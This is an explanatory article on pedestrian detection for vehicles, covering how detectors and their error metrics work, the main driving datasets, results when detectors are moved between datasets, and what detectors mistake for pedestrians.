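# Pedestrian detection in new driving environments: why detectors raise false alarms and how they are adapted

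## How pedestrian detectors work and how their errors are counted

Pedestrian detection means finding the people in an image and drawing a rectangular box around each one. Cars with a forward-facing camera use it to warn the driver or to brake, and driverless cars use it to decide when to yield. A detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that learns from images in which human annotators have already drawn the boxes. It can miss a person, which risks a collision. It can also report a person where there is only a tree trunk or a shop window, and the car may then brake hard on a clear road with traffic behind it.

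The acceptable rate of each error depends on whether a human driver is also watching the road. According to Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, a correct detection rate of about 90% is enough for driver assistance, provided that the false-alarm rate is "essentially zero". A driverless car needs a much better detector because it has no driver to catch what the system misses.

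False alarms and missed pedestrians both tend to increase when a detector is used on streets unlike those it was trained on. This is partly because of how the detector produces bounding boxes and partly because of how researchers count its errors.

### From an image to a list of boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the detector that a lot of later pedestrian research started from, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still covers it. Suppose the input is a street photograph of 1000 by 600 pixels. A stack of convolutional layers, which are banks of small learned filters, turns it into a feature map, a grid of roughly 60 by 40 cells in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing the patch of image around it. In the larger of the two networks that Ren and colleagues tried, a prediction at one cell depends on an area 228 pixels across, so a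 shape's score can be affected by its surroundings as well as by the shape itself.

The network places nine reference boxes, called anchors, at every cell, one for each combination of three sizes and three proportions. This gives about 20,000 candidates per image. For each anchor, the network computes a score for whether it contains any object, plus four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit that object.

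Many anchors land on the same object, so the list contains many near-copies. Non-maximum suppression shortens the list. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. In the system of Ren and colleagues, this leaves about 2,000 boxes, and at most 300 of the highest-scoring go on to a second stage. There the network uses the features inside each box to classify it (here, as pedestrian or background), correct the box again and assign a confidence score between 0 and 1.

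A further round of suppression then removes duplicate pedestrian boxes. Braun and colleagues found that it also deleted boxes around real people who stood close together, because their boxes overlapped as much as two boxes around one person would. It kept duplicates when a person's pose produced two boxes of very different shape. A stricter limit on overlap would remove more duplicates but also more real people.

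In the last step, the system discards every box whose confidence score falls below a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but also keeps more false boxes. The network learns to produce these scores from training, and boxes scored 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right 90% of the time, especially on streets where nobody has checked the detector's accuracy.

Single-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD skip the proposals and score candidate boxes directly. They also output a list of scored boxes, so researchers can evaluate them in the same way as two-stage detectors.

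When Ren and colleagues train the proposal stage, they count an anchor as an object if it overlaps a labelled box strongly and as background if it overlaps every labelled box only weakly. Each training step uses a random sample of 256 anchors from one image, and normally at least half of them are background. The detector therefore learns what non-pedestrians look like from whatever else was in the streets in the training images.

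### Matching boxes to people

To grade a detector, researchers compare its boxes with those that the annotators drew. The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

If a person's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, a reported box of the same size placed 10 pixels too far to the right overlaps it by 3,000 pixels. Together the two boxes cover 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. If the reported box is 15 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to 0.45.

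The usual overlap threshold for a match is 0.5. In *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), Dollár, Wojek and colleagues set out the matching procedure that most later work follows, and they found that the exact threshold hardly affected results below about 0.6. The procedure goes through the boxes from most to least confident and matches each one to the labelled pedestrian it overlaps most. Each pedestrian can be matched only once. A matched box is a true positive, and an unmatched box is a false positive, even if it is a second box on a person already matched. An unmatched pedestrian is a false negative. The box that sat 15 pixels off therefore produces both a false positive and a false negative, even though it marks a person in roughly the right place.

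A raw count of false positives is therefore a poor measure of false braking. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) divide false positives into three types. A scale error is a box with the right centre but the wrong size. A localisation error is a box that overlaps a labelled person with an IoU of at least 0.25 but does not count as a match, such as the box 15 pixels off. All other false positives are ghost detections, boxes with no real pedestrian nearby. They argue that ghost detections disrupt an automated vehicle far more than an inaccurate box around a real crowd.

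Benchmarks also differ in what counts as an error. Annotators mark some areas as ignore regions, where a detection counts as neither correct nor wrong. In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) had annotators mark posters, statues, mannequins and reflections of people this way. Braun and colleagues also label posters and reflections, but count a detection there as a false positive.

### From counts to a score

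Once every box and every person has a label, four ratios follow, where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives at a given threshold:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{miss rate}=1-\text{recall}\qquad \text{FPPI}=\frac{FP}{\text{number of images}}$$

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of people found. FPPI stands for false positives per image. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) points out that an image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector should not report, so true negatives are not counted.

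All four change with the threshold, so researchers sweep it from high to low and summarise the resulting curve. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and higher is better. The log-average miss rate (LAMR) uses miss rate against FPPI, and lower is better. It takes the miss rate at nine FPPI levels, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and forms their geometric mean:

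$$\text{LAMR}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{f\in F}\ln m(f)\right),\qquad F=\{10^{-2},\,10^{-1.75},\,\dots,\,10^{0}\}$$

Here m(f) is the miss rate at the lowest threshold that keeps FPPI at or below f. Four of the nine levels are below 0.1, so much of the score depends on how many people a detector finds while averaging fewer than one false box per ten images.

To see how these summaries score a detector, suppose a test set has ten images and four labelled pedestrians, and a detector reports five boxes. Three match a pedestrian (P), two are false (F), and the detector misses the fourth pedestrian. The table gives both scores for three possible orders of the boxes, with the most confident box on the left.

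| Order of the boxes | AP | LAMR |
|---|---|---|
| P P P F F | 0.75 | 25% |
| P F P P F | 0.60 | 41% |
| F P P P F | 0.48 | 46% |

In the middle row, each correct box raises recall by a quarter, so AP is the sum of the precision at each correct box divided by four. The first box is correct (precision 1), the third makes two correct out of three (0.67), and the fourth makes three out of four (0.75). The missed person adds nothing, so AP is (1 + 0.67 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.60. Some benchmarks smooth the precision-recall curve first, which changes the figure slightly. For LAMR, one false box in ten images is an FPPI of 0.1. The four strictest FPPI levels allow no false box, so only the first detection counts and three of the four people are missed. The other five levels allow the false box and therefore include the two correct boxes below it, so only one person in four is missed. The geometric mean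 of four miss rates of 0.75 and five of 0.25 is 0.41.

At the lowest threshold, all three lists have 60% precision, 75% recall and 0.2 false positives per image, and they differ only in order. The false box at the end of each list doesn't lower the score, because no real pedestrian ranks below it, while a false box near the top lowers the score for every real pedestrian below it. The order also matters for a vehicle that has to pick one threshold, because only the first list has a threshold that keeps all three people and drops both false boxes. A method can therefore improve both scores without finding any more people, just by moving false boxes down the list.

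Researchers on driving have mostly preferred LAMR. Dollár and colleagues reasoned that a car can tolerate only a limited number of false positives per image, however many pedestrians are present, and *SecMLOps* (2026) repeats the argument. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 FPPI as a reasonable working point for a real system. At that rate, a detector processing all 20 images a second from the camera that recorded EuroCity Persons would produce two false boxes every second. A vehicle could not brake for each of them, so it needs more evidence than one box in one image before braking.

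LAMR also averages over pedestrians who differ greatly in how much they matter to a moving car. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors and scored them separately on clearly visible pedestrians at least 190 pixels tall, which means within about 22 metres, their estimate of the braking distance at 30 km/h. On the standard measure, detectors using the HRNet feature extractor clearly beat those using ResNet-50 with a feature pyramid, averaging 9.1% against 11.6%. For the nearby pedestrians, with only ghosts counted as false positives, the averages were 1.6% and 1.9%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. They then lowered each detector's threshold until it missed as few of the nearby pedestrians as it could. The best result at that setting, 0.48 ghosts per image, came from a ResNet-50 detector that would not have been chosen on its standard score.

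### The main datasets

Research on detectors in new places often uses the same seven image datasets. Braun and colleagues compiled most of the figures below for the first four.

| Dataset | Place | Conditions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Los Angeles | day, dry | about 250,000 video frames |
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | day, dry | about 15,000 images |
| CityPersons | 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries | day, three seasons | 5,000 images, 35,000 people |
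| EuroCity Persons | 31 cities in 12 European countries | day and night, dry and wet, four seasons | 47,300 images, 238,200 people |
| KAIST | South Korea | day and night, colour and thermal cameras | about 95,000 image pairs |
| BDD100K | United States | day and night, varied weather | 100,000 images |
| MS COCO | photographs from the web | everyday scenes, not a driving dataset | about 328,000 images |

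A pedestrian dataset can have many images but few different people. The Caltech frames come from continuous video and show only about 2,300 different people, most of them many times. Zhang and colleagues counted 1,273 different people in Caltech's training set and 19,654 in the CityPersons training set, which has a small fraction as many images.

### Three ways a new place can differ

A detector's source domain is the set of images it was trained on, and its target domain is the set of images it later has to work on. Domain shift is any difference between the two that changes how well the detector works. The term covers at least three kinds of shift, which call for different remedies.

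Night, rain, winter coats or a different camera can change the pixels that the same person or wall produces. Darkness alone can increase errors. In one experiment by Braun and colleagues, a detector trained by day had a LAMR of 33.4% at night, against 18.6% for one trained at night. Some apparent loss of this kind comes from differences in labelling, which can lower a detector's score even when it detects people just as well. CityPersons gives every walking person a box 0.41 times as wide as it is tall, while the EuroCity annotators drew boxes tight around the body. If a CityPersons-style box is perfectly centred on a tight label of the same height but half the width, the IoU is exactly 0.5, the threshold below which the detection counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

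The number of pedestrians can change too, and here precision moves while the detector stays exactly the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a formula for comparing precision fairly across datasets. Counted per image, with recall r, N people and f false positives, it reads:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rN}{rN+f}$$

A detector that finds 90% of people and makes 0.1 false boxes per image will have lower precision on a dataset with fewer people per image. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reports 6.47 people per image for CityPersons and 0.32 for Caltech. On 1,000 CityPersons images, this detector would produce 5,823 correct boxes and 100 false ones, so its precision would be about 98%, with one box in 59 wrong. On 1,000 Caltech images, it would produce 288 correct boxes and the same 100 false ones, so its precision would fall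 to about 74%, with about one box in four wrong.

The number of pedestrians per Caltech frame is uncertain. Dollár and colleagues report 1.4 labels per frame, which would put precision at about 93%. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) describes a standard training set of 4,250 Caltech frames with about 1,600 usable pedestrians, or 0.38 per frame. The lower count probably leaves out people who are very small or mostly hidden. The direction of the effect is the same with either figure, and the effect also appears within single datasets. EuroCity Persons averages 9.5 pedestrians per image in Lyon and 1.8 in Leipzig, where it rained during the recording. About half of all Caltech frames contain no pedestrian, so every box the detector reports in them is false.

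This change affects AP but not FPPI or LAMR, which do not depend on how many people are present as long as the detector finds the same share of them. For someone designing a braking system, FPPI helps in judging how often the car might brake unnecessarily, and precision helps in judging how far to trust a particular box. The calculation assumes that recall and false positives per image stay the same, which they rarely do when a detector is moved to another city.

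Finally, the target domain may contain objects that never appeared in the source images, such as an unfamiliar design of bollard or a local style of street sign. The detector has to score them without having been trained to treat them as background. Experiments by Braun and colleagues suggest how much such training examples matter. Their baseline detector had a LAMR of 9.4%. This rose to 11.7% when they deleted a quarter of the pedestrian labels, so that training could treat unlabelled people as background, but only to 10.0% when they trained on a random three quarters of the data, correctly labelled. Labelling 11,000 pedestrian-like false detections as real people raised it to 12.7%, whereas a larger share of false labels at random places made no difference. Labelling cyclists and other riders, who are easily confused with pedestrians, as a separate class reduced LAMR from 11.0% to 10.3%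 when riders mistaken for pedestrians were counted as errors.

In practice, the three changes occur together. From CityPersons to Caltech, the resolution drops from 2048 by 1024 pixels to 640 by 480, the scenes become less crowded, and the street furniture changes from German to Californian. A single score from such a test measures the combined effect, so finding out which changes hurt performance requires further experiments.

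## Detectors trained in one place and tested in another

Hasan and colleagues ran such experiments in a study that appeared as a preprint in 2020 and at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2021. They trained each of eight detectors on either Caltech or CityPersons, then tested it on the other dataset without adjustment. The scores are log-average miss rates, so lower is better. Unless noted, they cover the standard "reasonable" subset, which contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with at least 65% of the body visible.

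Five of the eight detectors were designed for pedestrians. CSP has no anchors and predicts the centre point and height of each person. ALFNet starts from anchors and refines them in several steps, PRNet targets partly hidden people, and BGCNet builds on ideas similar to CSP's. The fifth is a version of Faster R-CNN that Zhang and colleagues tuned for CityPersons. The other three are general object detectors trained to find people: a plain Faster R-CNN, another with a newer backbone (the part of the network that turns the image into a feature map), and Cascade R-CNN. Cascade R-CNN passes each candidate box through several classifiers in a row, each of which must reject harder false positives than the last.

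| Detector | Backbone | Caltech test, Caltech training | Caltech test, CityPersons training | CityPersons test, CityPersons training | CityPersons test, Caltech training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, tuned for pedestrians | VGG-16 | 8.7 | 21.1 | 15.4 | 46.9 |
| ALFNet | ResNet-50 | 6.1 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 47.3 |
| CSP | ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| PRNet | ResNet-50 | – | 10.7 | 10.8 | – |
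| BGCNet | HRNet | 4.1 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 41.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, plain | VGG-16 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 24.1 | 52.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, newer backbone | ResNeXt-101 | 9.7 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | HRNet | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 36.5 |

Caltech is an easier test than CityPersons, so scores are comparable only when they come from the same test images. Cascade R-CNN trained on CityPersons scores 8.8 on Caltech and 11.2 on CityPersons itself, where lower is better. This difference doesn't show that moving to a new place helped the detector.

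On the Caltech test, CSP's miss rate rises from 5.0 to 12.1 when the training images come from CityPersons instead of Caltech. BGCNet's rises from 4.1 to 10.2 and Cascade R-CNN's from 6.2 to 8.8, so the best detector when trained on Caltech is no longer the best when trained on CityPersons. Miss rates rise by 6.1 to 12.4 points for the four pedestrian-specific detectors with scores for both training sets, and by 2.1 to 5.4 points for the three general detectors.

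Every design does much worse when trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons than in the reverse direction. The seven detectors with a score for this test have average miss rates from 36.5% to 52.4%, even though the pedestrians are fairly large and mostly visible.

### Designs fitted to one benchmark

Hasan and colleagues give two causes. First, researchers have fitted pedestrian detectors to the benchmarks they compete on. For example, a designer can choose anchor sizes to match the heights of people in CityPersons, where images are 2048 pixels wide, but people of those heights may be rare in Caltech's 640-pixel-wide images. CSP and BGCNet also rely on boxes with a fixed aspect ratio, which suits some datasets' labels better than others'.

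The two Faster R-CNN detectors with the VGG-16 backbone differ only in tuning, so comparing them tests the explanation directly. The tuned version has anchors matched to the data, enlarged input images, a finer feature grid, a different training algorithm and special handling of ignore regions. When both are trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, the plain version does better, 17.6 against 21.1, which fits the explanation. With the datasets swapped, the tuned version does better, 46.9 against 52.4. The results therefore support the explanation only for training on CityPersons and testing on Caltech. Even there, they can't show which of the five changes made the tuned version worse.

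The detectors also used different backbones, which further complicates the comparison. Cascade R-CNN used HRNet, which preserves detail on small figures by keeping a high-resolution feature map throughout, while CSP, ALFNet and PRNet used the older ResNet-50. In a separate experiment, Hasan and colleagues changed only the backbone of Cascade R-CNN, trained it on two large collections of non-driving and mixed images, and tested it on CityPersons. It scored 16.0 with ResNet-50 and 12.8 with HRNet. They also gave CSP the HRNet backbone, and its score on Caltech after CityPersons training improved from 12.1 to 10.1, closing 2.0 points of the original 3.3-point gap to Cascade R-CNN.

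BGCNet, which already used HRNet, beats Cascade R-CNN by more than two points when the training and test images come from the same dataset. When they come from different datasets, it trails Cascade R-CNN by 1.4 points on Caltech and 4.9 on CityPersons. Cascade R-CNN's general design therefore still seems to help across datasets, though less than the first table suggests.

### Training data with too few different people

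The second cause they propose is the small number and variety of people in driving datasets. Training the same detector on different data tests this explanation, and the next table shows the results for Cascade R-CNN with HRNet.

| Training images | Caltech test | CityPersons test | EuroCity Persons test (day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 6.2 | 36.5 | – |
| CityPersons | 8.8 | 11.2 | 17.4 |
| EuroCity Persons | 8.1 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
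| CrowdHuman | 3.4 | 15.1 | 17.9 |
| Wider Pedestrian | 3.2 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| CrowdHuman, then EuroCity Persons | 2.9 | 10.3 | – |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 2.5 | 9.7 | – |

CrowdHuman contains 15,000 photographs from the web, with about 23 people in each. Wider Pedestrian has 90,000 images from surveillance cameras and vehicles, though Hasan and colleagues group it with the web datasets.

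A detector trained only on CrowdHuman has a miss rate of 3.4 on Caltech, a little over half that of the same detector trained on Caltech. On people who are mostly hidden, its miss rate is 32.3, against 55.3 for the Caltech-trained version, which fits the idea that training on crowded photographs helps detectors find partly hidden people. But on people between 50 and 75 pixels tall, who tend to be further from the car, it has a higher miss rate, 11.2 against 7.4.

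Web images are not always a good substitute for driving images. On CityPersons, training on CrowdHuman's web images gives 15.1, well behind the 10.9 from EuroCity Persons, whose images also come from cars in European cities. EuroCity Persons has about seven times as many training images as CityPersons, and training on it slightly beats training on CityPersons itself, which is encouraging for anyone who has to launch in a city without labelled images. The paper concludes that variety helps most when the target dataset is small and repetitive, and that similarity to the target matters more when it is large and difficult.

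The general detector, Cascade R-CNN, does not score best in all of these comparisons. After training on CrowdHuman, CSP with HRNet scores 11.8 on CityPersons, 3.3 points better than Cascade R-CNN.

More recent work also found that the number of training images is a poor predictor of how well a detector works on other datasets. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents an infrared and colour dataset from the sensor maker Lynred, tested a small YOLOv8 detector across several datasets. Models trained on LLVIP did poorly on the others, even though LLVIP is far larger than most of them.

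### Varied images first, driving images second

A detector might benefit from both variety and similarity if it learns from each in turn, an approach Hasan and colleagues call progressive training. They first train the detector on a large, varied dataset such as Wider Pedestrian, then continue training it on a driving dataset similar to the target, here EuroCity Persons. Neither stage uses any images from the dataset on which they test the detector.

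Cascade R-CNN trained this way scores 9.7 on CityPersons and 2.5 on Caltech, which is 1.5 and 3.7 points better than the same detector trained on each dataset's own labelled images. The human baseline on Caltech is 0.88.

The order in which datasets are used for training matters as well as their content. Merging CrowdHuman, Wider Pedestrian and EuroCity Persons into one training set gives 10.9 on CityPersons, the same as EuroCity Persons alone. Training on the first two and then on EuroCity Persons improves the result to 9.7. One likely reason is that the other images outnumber the EuroCity ones by almost five to one in the merged set, so the network doesn't specialize in images taken from a car.

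Progressive training also helped Cascade R-CNN with a MobileNet backbone, a much smaller network that fits on limited hardware. It scored 19.1 on CityPersons after training on EuroCity alone, and 11.4 after training on Wider Pedestrian and then EuroCity.

A follow-up paper, *Pedestrian Detection: Domain Generalization, CNNs, Transformers and Beyond* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2022), added results for CSP that make the method look less dependable. On CityPersons, CSP gains about as much as Cascade R-CNN. On Caltech, its score worsens from 4.8 after CrowdHuman alone to 11.0 after the EuroCity stage. With Wider Pedestrian as the first stage, it worsens from 3.4 to 8.6. EuroCity training alone gives CSP 10.4 on Caltech, so the second stage seems to have removed most of the benefit of the first. Someone adapting a detector this way would need some labelled images from the target city to know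 whether the second stage had helped or hurt.

Labels from the target dataset still help. The follow-up adds a third training stage on the target dataset's training images, which improves Cascade R-CNN from 9.7 to 7.5 on CityPersons and from 2.5 to 1.7 on Caltech.

### Transformers, and a score that does not fit

The 2022 follow-up also compared HRNet, a convolutional network, with the Swin Transformer as the backbone of Cascade R-CNN. A transformer combines information from different patches of the image using learned weights. Swin does this only among patches in the same window, and the windows shift from layer to layer.

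Swin did better than HRNet when the training and test images both came from European driving datasets. Trained on CityPersons and tested on EuroCity Persons, for instance, it scored 14.8 against HRNet's 17.4 (lower is better). But when both were trained on CrowdHuman and tested on Caltech, HRNet did better, scoring 3.4 against 10.1. The authors concluded that convolutional networks cope better with large domain shifts, and suggested that this was because researchers have spent more years optimising them.

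The reported results allow another reading. Swin scores between 8.0 and 10.1 on Caltech under all six training regimes, and the 8.0 comes from a regime that includes Caltech itself, so the difference between source and target data can't be the main cause of its trouble there. The cause is probably related to Caltech's small, low-resolution pedestrians. On people 50 to 75 pixels tall, Swin's miss rate after web or progressive training is between 28 and 37, while HRNet's is about 10 to 11. On the other two datasets, the same kinds of training give HRNet the better score in four of six comparisons, by 3.2 points at most.

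In the 2020 study, the score of 19.4 for CSP with HRNet, trained and tested on EuroCity Persons, looks like an error. Cascade R-CNN scores 6.9 in the same setting. CSP scores almost the same on EuroCity Persons after training on CityPersons (19.6) or CrowdHuman (19.8), so training on the target dataset apparently did not help. The training itself seems to have worked, because the same EuroCity-trained model scores 11.5 on CityPersons and 10.4 on Caltech. The 19.4 appears again in the follow-up, without an explanation.

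A fault in how CSP was run on EuroCity images would explain its poor scores there better than its fixed box proportion does, though nothing published confirms such a fault. CSP's fixed-proportion boxes don't match the EuroCity labels, which annotators drew tight around the body. But Cascade R-CNN learned those tight boxes and still scored 10.9 against the fixed-proportion labels of CityPersons. The overlap between two boxes is the same whichever is the label, so the mismatch should affect both detectors similarly. Until someone repeats the test, CSP's EuroCity scores are weak evidence that detectors designed for pedestrians transfer badly.

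### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors still lose much of their accuracy when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. *Beyond Boundaries* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a DETR-family detector, which uses a transformer to predict a set of boxes directly. When trained on Cityscapes, the street images from which CityPersons was made, it reaches an AP for people of 43.7 on BDD100K. The same type of detector reaches 74.9 when trained with BDD100K's own labels.

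In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), a YOLOv7 pedestrian detector trained only on KITTI scores 11.1% on BDD100K, 56.2 points lower than on KITTI. The researchers started from random weights to isolate the effect of the dataset. Developers nearly always start from weights pretrained on a large image collection, so a deployed detector's score should drop less.

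Varied pre-training also remains useful for detection in an unseen city. *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (Pham, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition where entrants could see neither the training images nor the test city. The team first trained on 40,000 images from several traffic datasets, replacing every label with "object" to avoid conflicts between class definitions, and then on the competition's data. The full system scored 47.53, about 24 points above the baseline. Pre-training accounts for only part of that gain, because the team also changed the image resolution and the augmentation. This is indirect evidence about pedestrians seen from a car, because the images come from fixed traffic cameras and show mostly vehicles, and the test set includes the training city.

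The larger change since 2020 is the open-vocabulary detector, which accepts the name of a class as text. It represents each candidate box and a word such as "person" as vectors (lists of numbers) in a shared space, and scores the box by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Developers train it on very large collections of images with text. They can then use it "zero-shot" on a driving dataset, meaning without training on that dataset, although its training images will have included plenty of streets. This takes Hasan and colleagues' advice about broad data much further than they did.

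The results so far are mixed. Yao and colleagues tested one such detector, Grounding DINO, on Foggy Cityscapes, a version of Cityscapes with artificial fog. Grounding DINO reached an AP of 33.4 for people. A DETR detector trained on clear Cityscapes images reached 38.9 with a ResNet-50 backbone and 49.3 with Swin-B, the backbone that Grounding DINO also used. The DETR detector has an advantage in this test because the foggy images show the same kind of streets, through the same cameras, as the images it was trained on, and the labels follow the same rules.

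Grounding DINO did much better on ACDC, a dataset of real driving images taken in bad weather and at night. The table compares its AP for people with that of two detectors trained on labelled Cityscapes images and then adapted to ACDC without labels.

| ACDC condition | Grounding DINO, zero-shot (Swin-B) | DRU, adapted (ResNet-50) | Yao and colleagues' method, adapted (Swin-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
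| Snow | 66.5 | 37.7 | 51.7 |
| Rain | 41.9 | 35.8 | 49.0 |
| Night | 42.3 | 24.7 | 33.2 |
| Fog | 61.9 | 50.0 | 65.3 |

Grounding DINO outperforms the adapted ResNet-50 detector in all four conditions. It outperforms the detector that shares its backbone in snow and at night, but does worse in rain and fog. That second detector was trained partly on Grounding DINO's detections.

The central finding of 2020 therefore still holds: a score on one dataset is a poor guide to performance on another, and broad training data narrows the gap but doesn't close it. It is less clear whether general designs still transfer better than pedestrian ones, because none of these newer tests includes a design like CSP or BGCNet, and they report AP, which can't be converted into a log-average miss rate. The transformer result of 2022 looks weaker now, because in Yao and colleagues' fog test a detector with even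 the smallest Swin backbone reached 45.0 before any adaptation, 6.1 points above ResNet-50. Grounding DINO dates from 2024 at the latest, and newer open-vocabulary models may do better.

### How much of the loss is real

Some of the loss in all these tests comes from labels. Belal, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *VLOD-TTA*, measured this for YOLO-World, a fast open-vocabulary detector, on Cityscapes. The dataset labels cyclists and motorcyclists as "rider", separate from "person", and YOLO-World often put a good box around a rider and called it a person. Its AP for people was 17.8. When the researchers merged the two classes, it rose to 23.2 with no change to the detector. A car has to brake for both, so those errors existed only in the scoring. (Both figures are low partly because the authors follow the rules of the COCO benchmark, which also average over much stricter overlap thresholds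 than 0.5.)

Image size had a larger effect. YOLO-World normally shrinks its input to 640 by 640 pixels, which leaves few pixels for a distant pedestrian in an image originally 2048 pixels wide. At 1024 by 1024, its average score over all Cityscapes classes rose from 18.8 to 28.5. A poor zero-shot score can therefore be due to a default setting as much as to unfamiliar streets.

More importantly for braking, the log-average miss rate does not distinguish false alarms from failures to detect people. If a detector is moved to a city where it gives many shop windows a score of 0.9, the stricter false-positive levels require a threshold above 0.9, and every pedestrian with a score of 0.8 then counts as missed. The miss rate also rises if the detector fails to detect people, but that fault leads to collisions, whereas false alarms lead to needless braking.

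Hasan and colleagues' tables do not separate the two. The example images in the follow-up show only misses, where CSP overlooked people because they were blurred, dimly lit, small or partly hidden. The filtered miss rate that Feifel and colleagues propose would separate the two, but it requires pixel-level outlines of objects. CityPersons gets these outlines from Cityscapes. Caltech has only boxes, so when a detector is tested there, someone has to sort its false detections by hand.

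## What detectors mistake for pedestrians

In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, five researchers sorted the false detections that Checkerboards made on the Caltech benchmark by hand. Checkerboards was the best detector on that benchmark in 2015, and its design is older than that of the networks described so far. It applies hand-designed filters to maps of colour and edge direction, and a large set of decision trees turns the results into a score.

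The researchers set the threshold for Checkerboards to allow 0.1 false positives per image. On the 4,024 test frames, the detector produced 402 false positives and missed 148 pedestrians. *Taking a Deeper Look at Pedestrians* (Hosang, Omran and colleagues, 2015) puts the number of pedestrians in this test set at about 1,000. Checkerboards therefore found about 850 of them, and roughly one in three of its detections was false.

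The 402 false positives fell into eleven kinds. The most common were background errors, which overlap no labelled person. Most of these were upright structures, tree leaves and traffic lights. Localisation errors overlap a labelled person, and most were second boxes on someone the detector had already found. The rest came from labelling errors. In most of these, the annotators should have drawn an ignore region, and in a few they had missed a real person.

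Detectors of this type mistake upright structures for pedestrians partly because they score one small window at a time. A pedestrian-sized crop of a tree trunk has two long vertical edges, like a standing body, and doesn't show that the trunk continues upward for several metres. The researchers therefore recommended giving detectors a taller view of the scene. They also re-scored the candidate boxes with VGG, a convolutional network, which reduced background errors considerably, but these remained the main source of error.

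Most of the 148 missed pedestrians were small or partly hidden. Small figures in these images are often blurred or badly exposed too, so the researchers measured size, blur and contrast separately and found that only size was related to the errors. People seen from the side also tended to get low scores, possibly because most people in the training images walk along the pavement, parallel to the car. That would be a serious weakness in a braking system, since people crossing the road appear side-on to the camera.

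### Background errors and badly placed boxes

A count gives equal weight to all false positives, but the log-average miss rate (LAMR) depends heavily on the most confident ones. Hosang and colleagues had measured the effect on LAMR a year earlier with an oracle test, in which they deleted every false positive that touched a labelled person and recalculated the score. LAMR improved by only about 2 points for every method they tested, so they concluded that almost all the harmful errors were background. This surprised them, because the highest-scoring false positives had looked like badly placed boxes.

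All four of them then worked on the 2016 study, which reached a different conclusion. In its oracle tests, deleting the localisation errors improved the scores of most of the eight leading detectors about as much as deleting the background errors did.

The two studies averaged the miss rate over different ranges. Hosang and colleagues used the standard range, from 0.01 to 1 false positives per image (FPPI), while the 2016 comparison extended it down to 0.0001. On 4,024 frames, 0.01 FPPI allows 40 false boxes and 0.0001 allows none, so half of the longer range (on its logarithmic scale) depends on the 40 most confident false boxes. The 2016 researchers found that deleting localisation errors helped mainly where few false positives were allowed, and deleting background errors helped mainly where more were allowed. This agrees with what Hosang and colleagues saw among the highest-scoring boxes,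 so the choice of range probably explains much of the disagreement.

Another part may come from reading too much into a gain of 2 points. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people at 0.01 FPPI, 20% at 0.1 and 10% at 1, which gives a LAMR of 20%. Suppose also that, at every threshold, half of its false boxes touch a person and the other half lie on background. Deleting the half that touch a person lets the detector reach each miss rate at half the previous FPPI, and LAMR falls to about 16%. Deleting the background half instead also gains only about 4 points. On the same curve, a gain of 2 points would mean that about 30% of the false boxes touched a person. Real curves have other slopes, but a small gain from deleting one kind of error doesn't show that the other kind causes nearly all the damage. The supplement to *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* gives a similar warning about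 plots with logarithmic axes.

The strict end of the range matters more for a vehicle. At 20 images a second, 0.01 FPPI means a false box every five seconds on average, and 0.0001 means one about every eight minutes. A second box on a real pedestrian doesn't make a car brake unnecessarily, so background errors matter more for false braking, even where both kinds of error raise LAMR equally.

Braun and colleagues repeated the analysis for Faster R-CNN on EuroCity Persons and found the opposite trend. Localisation errors made up about 60% of false positives at 6 FPPI but only about 40% at 0.004 FPPI. They counted boxes touching an ignore region as localisation errors. Background errors outnumbered localisation errors among the detector's most confident false positives.

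The difference in detectors may explain the reversal. Faster R-CNN adjusts each box after scoring it and then suppresses duplicates. When the 2016 researchers added these two steps to VGG, confident duplicates were reduced to single boxes, and LAMR on Checkerboards' candidates improved from 15.3% to 11.1%. EuroCity images are also more crowded than Caltech's, so a stray low-scoring box is more likely to overlap a person by chance.

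### Posters, statues and reflections

Braun and colleagues also examined their detector's false positives at 0.3 FPPI. Clothes, pictures of people and reflections in shop windows were among the main causes. As the threshold rose, pictures and reflections made up a growing share of the false positives because other errors fell faster. A poster of a person looks much like a person inside the detection box, so most of the evidence for rejecting it is outside the box, such as the poster's frame or its height above the pavement.

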